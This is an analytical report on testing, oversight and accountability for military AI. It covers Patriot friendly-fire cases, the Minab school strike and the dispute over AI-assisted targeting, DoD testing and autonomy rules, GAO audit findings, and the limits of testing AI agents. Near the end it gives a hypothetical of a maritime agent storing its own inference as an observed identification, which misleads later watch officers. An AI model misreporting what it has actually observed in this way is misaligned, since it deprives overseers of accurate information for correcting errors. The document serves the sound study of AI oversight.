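According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's largely automatic operating procedures were designed for heavy missile attack, when most objects in the sky would be hostile. But in a month of major combat over Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

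Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500, but on the same figures, two of the eleven real objects that Patriot engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly. A detector's precision falls in the same way when targets are rare. The board added that with some 60 batteries on watch, friendly aircraft may have come into a Patriot radar's view millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure was liable to happen somewhere.

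A pass-fail trial could not have found a fault that rare. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 20,500 flights, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights without a shootdown, roughly one and a half times as many as the coalition made in the month. A deliberate search would have required far less testing. A tester who had read the criteria for anti-radiation missiles could have simulated one aircraft descending along a matching path with its transponder off, and checked which symbol appeared.

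The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley was wary of treating a human decision as a safeguard in itself. Automation had turned operators into supervisors who mostly watched but had to recognise the rare cases the computer got wrong. That takes more expertise than routine operation, yet the Army kept training crews mainly through set drills. The Tornado's loss supports Hawley's view, because a person decided to launch that missile, relying on the computer's label.

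### Maven in the Iran campaign

By 2026 American commanders had much faster tools for choosing targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications in one display. It proposes which unit should attack a target and with what weapon, and lets officers arrange the strike on the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military added Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets by type, rank them by importance, and get new lists based on damage reports.

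Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These totals do not show how many targets the software proposed and how many came from older lists. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

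### A school listed as a naval base

The Minab school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and occupied a former part of their base. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed that watchtowers had been removed and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, noted that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

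Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019. Her article was translated into Russian as InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), and the Los Angeles Times carried the same findings. The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database from which the US military develops targets. At least two tools for notes on imagery had never been connected to that database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

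Analysts checked the site several more times after 2019 without correcting the entry. In a letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The targeting staff reportedly used images about seven years old, but the fence was up by 2016, so images from 2019 would already have shown it. Old data, the usual explanation, therefore doesn't fully explain the error. A reviewer who starts from an entry marked "naval base" also has little reason to look for a school.

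In early July 2026, CNN reported that the military had also received warnings. Three sources told the network that senior officials had messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is not clear whether that platform was Maven. Two sources said that senior commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency" because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

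Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that coded the building as military. No public account describes what those officers had on their screens, or whether the alerts reached them as well as their superiors. It is also unclear whether anyone ordered target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that check on the first day of a campaign.

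### The count of the dead

Every published death toll depends at least partly on Iranian sources or on researchers working from outside the country. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said the strike had killed 150 students (Reuters, 2026). Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, most of them children. Bloomberg put the toll at nearly 200, including 120 children.

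Reports use the number 168 in two ways. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as the number of children killed, to which Iranian state media added 14 adults. A BBC report relayed by The Jerusalem Post gives it as the total number of deaths, including around 110 children. The conflict monitor Airwars spent months documenting names and ages and counted more than 100 schoolchildren, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. That count fits the BBC's and Bloomberg's figures, but it is a minimum because it was built from names, so it does not rule out 168 children.

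### An inquiry without a published report

Within a week, military analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had blamed outdated targeting data, according to people briefed on it. Cooper then appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate independently.

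That officer submitted findings in April. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers were still demanding the report in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). No official report has become public since. In September the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying that US officials had known within hours. An Iranian state outlet is an unreliable source on what the Pentagon concluded, though its account on this point broadly agrees with American reporting.

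CNN's sources also said nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike, and one attributed it to "damage control". A US official disagreed, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official also said Central Command had kept the report because the failures went back years and needed more examination. President Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

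Whoever is right about the motive, the delay had a practical consequence. According to CNN's sources, Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers while other commanders were still launching strikes. If a second school was on the target list for the same reason, the people best placed to find it may not have known what to look for.

### The dispute over AI's part

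Investigators considered whether an AI model or other software had caused the error. Officials told The New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and looked like a common human one. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The base was probably a deliberate target, one that analysts had chosen in advance for a list built up over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

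An older case shows that outdated data can lead to a strike on the wrong target even without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to look for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and gave the military the location of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead. Planners assumed that the CIA had checked the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens. The director of the CIA told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

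Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake in Minab, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. The information was available, but the argument depends on a check that, as far as anyone has reported, nobody ran. Software given the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding and asked to rank naval targets could have ranked the school along with the rest of the base. Human analysts did better than Maven in tests of recognising objects, so its record gives no reason to assume that it would have caught the error.

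Critics mostly focus on how AI affects human judgement and the spread of errors, not on whether a model mistook a school for a base. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgement. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who fears that reliance on the machine will make approval a formality. Witnesses made a similar case to Congress in September, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

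Some arithmetic helps in judging the argument about tempo. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target's entry with a recent image and search for its name. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. The two agencies that handle targeting data and imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts attached to the regional commands, so a quick check of the first day's list looks feasible if those analysts are free. A full check would take much longer. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies took more than a year to update several thousand old targets there with new images and other intelligence.

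A quick check might well have been enough for a building with a sports field and a website. The entry had been wrong for about ten years, including years when analysts reviewed it without time pressure, so the speed of AI-assisted targeting cannot explain why the error lasted. That speed may help explain why commanders passed over the warnings at the end, since a force that can strike thousands of targets in days needs thousands ready. But CNN's sources described a rush at the start of a war, and commanders could have felt rushed without Maven.

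However, Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. This is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's account of a target chosen long in advance, unless the software used the old list to make the new one. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. A published answer would settle much of this dispute. Until one appears, outdated data and failed checks are the best-supported cause, and AI's contribution to the pace is plausible but unproven.

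### Warnings that never arrived and warnings that did

Testers had seen the Patriot system misclassify tracks in the 1980s, but the crew at the console in 2003 were never told this and had learned to trust the system's labels. A clear instruction would have given them at least a chance to hold fire, though the experiment with the delayed map of friendly soldiers suggests that a warning alone might have changed little.

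In Minab the military had two pieces of information, which failed for different reasons. The analyst's note identified one building as changed, but it stayed in a tool that targeting staff did not use. The alerts in the targeting software reached them, but as reported these concerned the age of the intelligence in general. If most of the first day's targets carried such an alert, commanders could not have used it to identify the school, and would have had to choose between re-checking a great many targets and re-checking none.

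Linking the tools would therefore have helped more than making the alerts louder. Software could have moved any target with both an old date and an analyst's note to the top of the queue, which might have left a few dozen cases to examine instead of a thousand. For the rest, a lockout could have kept each old entry off the strike list until an analyst attached a recent image. Commanders in a hurry would have wanted a way to override the lockout, and in war they may have good reason to. But it is harder to carelessly approve an override for one named target, with a recorded reason, than to dismiss warnings about a whole list.

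Officers in the Minab case reportedly knew that the data were old, but nothing published shows that anyone who approved the strike knew about the school. The published evidence therefore does not establish that they knew the risk and accepted it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the law nonetheless required the attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that they clearly had not. The alerts the military had received strengthen that argument because they identified the missing precaution.

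### What investigators cannot count

An incident proves that a failure is possible under real conditions. It can also reveal combinations of conditions that test planners would be unlikely to try, such as a broad classification rule together with a dead transponder and a communications set still in transit. Investigators cannot calculate a failure rate from an incident, because they start from the harm and work backwards, and seldom learn how often the same conditions occurred without harm.

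The 41,000 flights give at least a rough denominator for Patriot, but nobody has published how often the system misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire. That count would help show whether the crew that fired was typical. If crews held fire 50 times rather than once, most were coping with these errors, and investigators could have learned a good deal from how they did it.

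The missing figures for Minab are how many targets commanders approved despite a warning about old intelligence, and how many of those targets had wrong entries in the database. Suppose commanders approved 1,300 such targets, a tenth of the total. If only one entry was wrong, the practice was still bad but the strike was also very unlucky, whereas 40 wrong entries would mean that the database was unfit for use. An inquiry into a single strike would produce much the same findings in either case. The Pentagon could distinguish the two cases by drawing 300 of those targets at random and checking each entry against images from just before the strike. If all 300 were correct, the error rate would very probably be below 1 per cent.

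Whether an error is investigated also depends on how much harm it causes. If the same outdated database had led to a missile strike on an empty warehouse, reporters would not have compared satellite images, and the military probably would not have appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. Investigations therefore over-represent mistakes that kill many people in a recognisable place.

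Investigators also have trouble ranking causes. The British board listed several factors behind the loss of the Tornado. Changing any one of them might have saved the crew, but that does not show which change would prevent the most accidents. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would help only when the system mistakes something else for one, while better communications might help with many kinds of error. Investigators could compare the two changes in a simulator by rerunning the same night with one factor changed at a time.

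The public depends on the military to release an investigation's findings. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its findings on Patriot, and the Minab investigation has reached the public through leaks. Unnamed sources may be accurate and still have an interest in the result. Intelligence officials have reason to stress that commanders ignored warnings, while commanders have reason to blame faulty intelligence. Interviews cited by Just Security suggest that signals from senior leaders can also shape the scope and outcome of a military investigation.

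When the official record has gaps, less reliable accounts can fill them. In March 2026, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, stated that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", had caused the error. A week earlier, officials had told The New York Times that this was unlikely. A researcher's count of AI accidents would include or omit Minab depending on which source they used.

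## What official rules require and what audits found

The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their computer's labels and had little practice with false ones. American rules now require testers to study the users of an AI-enabled system as well as the system itself, including whether users can predict what it will do outside the conditions in which it works. How firmly such a rule binds a programme office often depends on whether it uses "must" or "may".

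### The manual on operational testing

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, issued in December 2024, governs operational tests of the AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Department of Defense buys. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, such as the drone's detector. For now it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so it would not cover the controllers that flew the X-62A.

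Some of the strictest clauses concern data. Developers fit a model to a training set and adjust its settings with a validation set. Developers and testers then score the finished model on a shared test set. For the operational test, testers use an independent set that has no pictures in common with the other sets, and they may not show it to the developers. Under a later clause, test agencies "must withhold and reserve the test datasets" for independent testing. Read literally, this conflicts with sharing the test set, so the clause presumably refers to the independent set.

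Secrecy matters because the version that scores best on shared pictures may be ahead partly by luck, as the best tool in DASH 3 may have been. Secret pictures can still be unrealistic. The independent set may contain real data, synthetic data or both, so a programme could rely entirely on simulated haze. A secret set also becomes less useful with repeated testing, because developers learn a little about it every time testers report a score. New pictures would solve that problem, but the manual lists expanding the independent set only among the things that testing "may include".

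The clauses on model cards and data cards are inconsistent. Under one, the test strategy "must" include both, but under another, the programme manager provides for such documents "as necessary". The first is more specific, and testers would have good reason to insist on it. Neither clause requires anyone to give the cards to a crew.

The clauses on users come closest to the problem of operating limits. Testers evaluate four things, among others:

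- how far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope
- whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission
- whether the instructions and other resources that users receive are good enough to operate the system properly
- "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system"

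The last item is poorly worded, because a crew that trusts a bad detector completely would score well on it.

The manual doesn't prescribe a way to measure prediction. For the drone, testers could pause the video as haze thickens and ask the crew whether the detector will find the vehicle about to appear. If crews predict correctly nine times in ten in clear air but five times in ten in haze, their predictions in haze are no better than guesses, and the instructions have failed to explain how haze affects the detector. Testers could then rewrite the card and repeat the exercise with a new crew. But no clause requires the instructions to state an operating limit, so a programme could evaluate its instructions thoroughly and still never tell crews when to stop relying on the detector.

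| Task | Wording in the manual |
|---|---|
| Withhold data for the independent test | Must |
| Test the model as part of the whole system, with its users | Must |
| Put model and data cards in the test strategy | Must, but elsewhere "as necessary" |
| Try deceptive inputs and poisoned training data in live-fire tests | Must |
| Set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding | Must |
| Evaluate users' predictions and their instructions | Will |
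| Test the model by itself | May |
| Enlarge the independent set over time | May |

"Will" reads as a duty here because the clause begins with the statement that test agencies "must" collect the data needed for the evaluation. Making it optional to test the model alone is harder to defend, because testers can run a model on thousands of pictures for little money, and without that step they may struggle to tell a weak model from a bad display.

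Even the firmest clauses of DoD Manual 5000.101 leave the hardest decisions to the programme. Test agencies must define what counts as an adequate test, but the manual gives only examples of what to consider, such as how different the test pictures are from the training pictures. It sets no number of trials, confidence level or pass mark, so either 29 trials or 29,000 could satisfy it. No single number would suit systems as different as a translation tool and a missile, but a commander learns very little from hearing that a system was "tested under DoD Manual 5000.101" unless someone also supplies the figures. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can also approve exceptions for programmes that the director's office oversees.

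One clause on test plans has a similar gap. Plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected bounds, but they do so with test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)". Testers who followed that wording closely would fly the drone in light haze but never in thick haze. They would have no evidence about the conditions in which, according to the manual, users should be able to predict the system's behavior.

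### Limits on autonomous weapons

Weapons are also subject to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets.

Testing, training and tactics together have to give "sufficient confidence" that such a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, the weapon itself has to apply this operating limit by breaking off the attack or obtaining more input from the operator.

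Suppose a commander lets a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, search a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes. A clock and a position sensor can enforce these limits, so they are much easier to build into software than a limit on haze. If testers flew the weapon 59 times and it stopped correctly every time, they could claim at least 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, for the conditions they flew in. The directive also requires confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who adapt. Testers should therefore jam satellite navigation on some of the flights, because a weapon that cannot determine its position cannot detect that it has left the square.

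A weapon that stays within its square search area can still hit the wrong things there. A farm lorry in the area is at risk for the full 20 minutes. Limits on time and area reduce the number of objects a faulty detector scans, and so the harm it can do, but they don't change its error rate.

The directive also requires the interface to show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. At Karbala in 2003, when the battery made its launchers ready, the computer fired because it was in automatic mode. A display showing "launchers ready: system will fire" might have prevented that. But under a narrow reading of the status clause, a light showing that the detector is on would be enough, even if the detector missed every vehicle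 in fog.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. A modified version needs fresh approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. This is a sensible response to distribution shift, because a new place or enemy can trigger fresh approval just as new code can. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that a change in the system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require it to be tested again.

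The senior review has wide exemptions. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against fast or massed attack don't need it if an operator supervises them and they aim at objects rather than people. That appears to describe a Patriot battery in automatic mode, the arrangement that killed Lieutenant White. Exempt weapons must still go through testing, so the duty to produce evidence remains.

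The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, which excludes much military AI. The drone in the running example is exempt if it carries only a camera, even though its crew reports targets for others to strike. Software that ranks targets, as the Maven Smart System does, is probably exempt too. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. The argument is strong where software shapes most of a decision before a person sees it, but it is hard to decide where the chain begins, since a weather forecast also affects which targets get hit.

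### Whether the texts still apply

The manual falls under DoDI 5000.98, an instruction on operational testing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists that instruction, dated December 2024, and shows no replacement in entries up to April 2026. The manual was therefore probably still in force in spring 2026, but the log doesn't show whether it still was by December. Some related rules have changed. In January 2026, for example, the Pentagon replaced its process for setting requirements, and Directive 3000.09 refers to the old process's manual. The Department of Defense's guidebooks on developmental testing are advice, so programmes can ignore them without breaking a rule.

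On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. Anyone who relies on the 2023 clauses needs to check first whether an update has replaced them. Yearly reviews could help, because a rule written before a new type of system exists may fit it badly. But a programme that takes four years to develop a weapon could have to follow four versions of the rule.

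Congress now requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. LawAI, which studies AI law, lists the waiver policy among the AI provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, along with a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. Notice after the fact won't stop a bad waiver, but it lets the committees know which weapons received one.

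### The British directive

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rule on the subject, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires the people concerned to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and another requires the system to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

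The British text covers the whole life of an AI system, from planning to disposal, and makes named senior officers answerable for responsible use in their organisations. The American manual covers one stage in much more detail, down to which pictures a developer may see. An American officer who wanted the same breadth would have to read the manual, the directive and at least one guidebook.

In the drone example, an inspector could cite the British principle of understanding to ask why a crew did not know about haze, while a tester could cite the American clauses to measure the crew's knowledge before the drone was fielded. Neither approach defines "reliable" numerically. A programme office should confirm that it has the current versions of JSP 936 and the American texts before relying on them.

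### What the October 2026 audit counted

In its October 2026 report, GAO examined how the Pentagon was carrying out its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for this approach, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort.

GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components and asked each about one AI use case. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the audit, lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The use cases included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers in the most detail.

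| Subject | Answers for the ten cases |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 offices had identified some, 4 had not |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

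The three officials who did not know about monitoring are the most worrying for anyone who has to write an operating limit, because a unit that does not monitor outputs may not notice that the limit is out of date. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage. Not yet knowing how a prototype will be monitored is different from not knowing how a system already in combat is monitored.

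Six offices that have looked for risks and found some may be managing risk better than four that have found none. To interpret these answers correctly, an evaluator would need to know what each office did to look for risks.

The four cases without matching requirements do not amount to four broken rules, since Czyz described the tenets as a memo and "not a department instruction". By contrast, where the manual on operational testing applies, the test strategy "must" document alignment with the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which are older than the tenets and overlap with them. A programme could therefore meet its own requirements and then find, late and at some expense, that its test strategy needs evidence nobody planned to collect.

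Bot Mutiny reports two survey comments that show how official duties can be hard to perform. The manual refers testers to the Responsible AI toolkit for details of the ethical principles, but a Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment. The manual also requires programme managers to give testers access to training data and technical specifications, but an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. Testers cannot use the manual to obtain that access if the contract did not include it.

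GAO warned that its ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses and thought the true number was higher. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 12 to 74 per cent of all cases. The survey closed on 14 August 2025, five months before the Pentagon's new AI strategy, so it cannot measure that strategy's effect on testing.

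The staffing figures describe the central office and do not depend on the survey. By February 2026, the division that runs Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the same count. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still has no charter. Of the 64 lines of effort, 29 were unfinished in April 2026, four years after the plan began.

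The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. Progress could be slow, judging by the response to an earlier audit, in which GAO urged the Pentagon to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, said it would need more money, and as of September 2025 had sent no update since the previous year's plan.

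These numbers don't measure how well a system works. An office could fill all ten posts, hold every meeting and complete all 64 lines of effort while a detector kept missing vehicles at dusk. One of the four cases without matching requirements could have excellent test results. The audit does identify places where reports of problems might not be passed on, since a commander who wants to know whether anyone is monitoring a fielded model needs someone to ask.

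### A faster strategy and a smaller test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to have someone outside the programme offices judge whether weapons were ready. The office wrote the AI manual. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from more than 90 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In his memo, he justified the cut by saying that a review had found redundant work that the law did not require.

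The cut reduced the number of people who review test plans and can object to them. Testing continued because the services' own test agencies run most operational trials. To find out whether tests got worse, an auditor would need to compare plans from before and after the cut and count how often the office had demanded changes.

The Department of Defense has also brought AI adoption and AI testing closer together. In August 2025 it moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Under Directive 3000.09, the Under Secretary also oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and is one of the three officials who approve their development. Having one official in charge can settle disputes quickly, which helps a good programme. But that official is now responsible for both the pace of adoption and much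 of the evidence that could slow it, so the operational test office is more important as a check, even though it is now smaller.

GAO reports that the January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. The strategy sets new timelines for development and directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions. These measurements could help testers if they cover errors as well as speed. The DASH experiments show how easily a force can publish results on speed without publishing results on errors.

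The strategy also says that Responsible AI should use models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. A supplier's usage policy differs from an operating limit because a supplier can object to a lawful use on principle, however well the model performs. But the two can overlap when a supplier forbids a use because its own tests went badly, and a force that removes such a restriction still needs to know about those tests.

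On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed a further reorganisation, the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo two months later set deadlines for creating it, with operations due to begin by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is not a test office, but its crews will have to work with the limits that testers write.

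### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argued for speed in a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR. He called military AI a race, complained of committee cycles that last months or years, and said that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument has a serious point, because soldiers keep dying from the problem a tool was meant to solve while testers examine the tool.

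Those who want careful testing also worry about soldiers. In a letter to Hegseth about the 90-day rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an incident, which gives adversaries a reason to provoke one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), his main complaint is that the compressed timetable may not leave enough time for analysis. GAO makes the milder argument that responsible development will let troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence.

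A hypothetical calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Crews searching by eye find 60 of the 100 hostile vehicles that pass in a year. They would find 93 with a good detector and 50 with a bad one, which would make them careless. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the detector is good.

If the force fields the detector at once and keeps it all year, crews can expect to find about 80 vehicles (0.7 × 93 + 0.3 × 50). If testers could tell instantly whether the detector was good, and the force rejected a bad one, crews could expect to find about 83 (0.7 × 93 + 0.3 × 60). But testing takes time, and during the test crews find vehicles at the lower rate they manage without the detector. On these figures, a test is worth waiting for if it takes less than about seven weeks. If the detector will stay in service for two years, that limit doubles to about 14 weeks.

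So the case for speed is good against a year-long test but poor against a month-long one. It is also weaker than calculated when errors kill people, because the calculation counts missed vehicles but not strikes on the wrong ones. Developers tend to be more optimistic about their own system than an independent tester would be, which is a reason to have someone else estimate the 70 per cent figure.

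CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants to make testing faster and better suited to AI. It recommends revising performance measures during development, because technical scores may not match results in operations. It also argues that test safety rules written for crewed aircraft are a poor fit for uncrewed systems. This is right about the risk to test pilots, but an uncrewed system can still kill people on the ground. Relaxing range safety rules also does not justify lowering the standard of proof before fielding.

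Supporters of early fielding can add that use produces evidence no test range can match, though only if somebody records the failures. A false alarm shows up on the screen, but a missed vehicle leaves no trace unless another sensor or a later search finds it. A unit may therefore use the drone for six months and grow more confident in the detector without learning how many vehicles it misses. The manual already requires a programme manager to decide what will trigger new tests after fielding. For the drone, the trigger might be three misses in any 20 vehicles confirmed by radar. A named officer would then have to pull the detector from use until testers had looked at the recordings.

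## Whether test results carry over to AI agents

The drone's detector receives a picture and returns boxes with scores, and it computes them the same way until someone installs a new version. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own tools and information. In most current agents, a program runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching a database. The program carries it out and feeds back the result, and the model proposes the next action.

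Suppose a commander asks an agent which vehicles used the coast road overnight. The agent might query the drone's detector, find that haze hid the road until four in the morning, and use radar instead. It could then ask a second agent to search patrol reports, write a summary and save notes for the following night. Testers may have tried this agent with fewer sources, no saved notes and no second agent. Any of those differences could change the answer, even though the unit's copy would have the same version number as the one tested.

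### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how far established testing methods suit AI agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted an activity as a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, and compared those assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as memory that lasts between sessions. They also interviewed about a dozen experts.

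They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each | It puts together new actions during use |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs beforehand | It chooses which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Tools and other agents join after fielding |
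| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that nobody specified |
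| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It works fast, changes, and hands tasks to other agents |

Testers already struggle to divide a learned detector's behaviour into neat classes. Agents make this harder because two actions of the same type can have very different consequences. In one of the review's examples, an agent that allocates forces proposes to reassign two units. One unit does maintenance, and the other is due to screen the main attack, which begins in an hour. A tester who puts both proposals in the class "reassign a unit" and tests only one may pick the harmless one.

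### A map passed from watch to watch

In one of the review's five command scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of activity at sea for a naval task group. The agent combines data from ship radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports, and queries whichever platform seems most likely to fill a gap. Each new watch officer inherits the map from the previous one.

The map does not distinguish the agent's own inferences from observations. In a hypothetical case, radar loses a fishing boat behind an island at 02:00 and picks up a contact of similar size on the far side at 02:40. The agent labels the contact "fishing boat". The officer who takes over at 04:00 cannot tell that no sensor has identified it. The agent also might not query another sensor, because the map no longer shows a gap there.

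Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would restore the system the testers evaluated, but Richard and colleagues point out that this would remove the continuity between watches that makes the agent useful.

The officer's difficulty comes from a scenario the researchers wrote, not from observation of a real system. Developers could store the source and time of every entry and mark which entries are inferences, but according to the review, such records are rare in practice. Testers could also plant a false inference in the agent's memory, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent drops it when a sensor contradicts it. They would need to check that the correction reaches every copy, because the agent may already have passed "fishing boat" to other agents.

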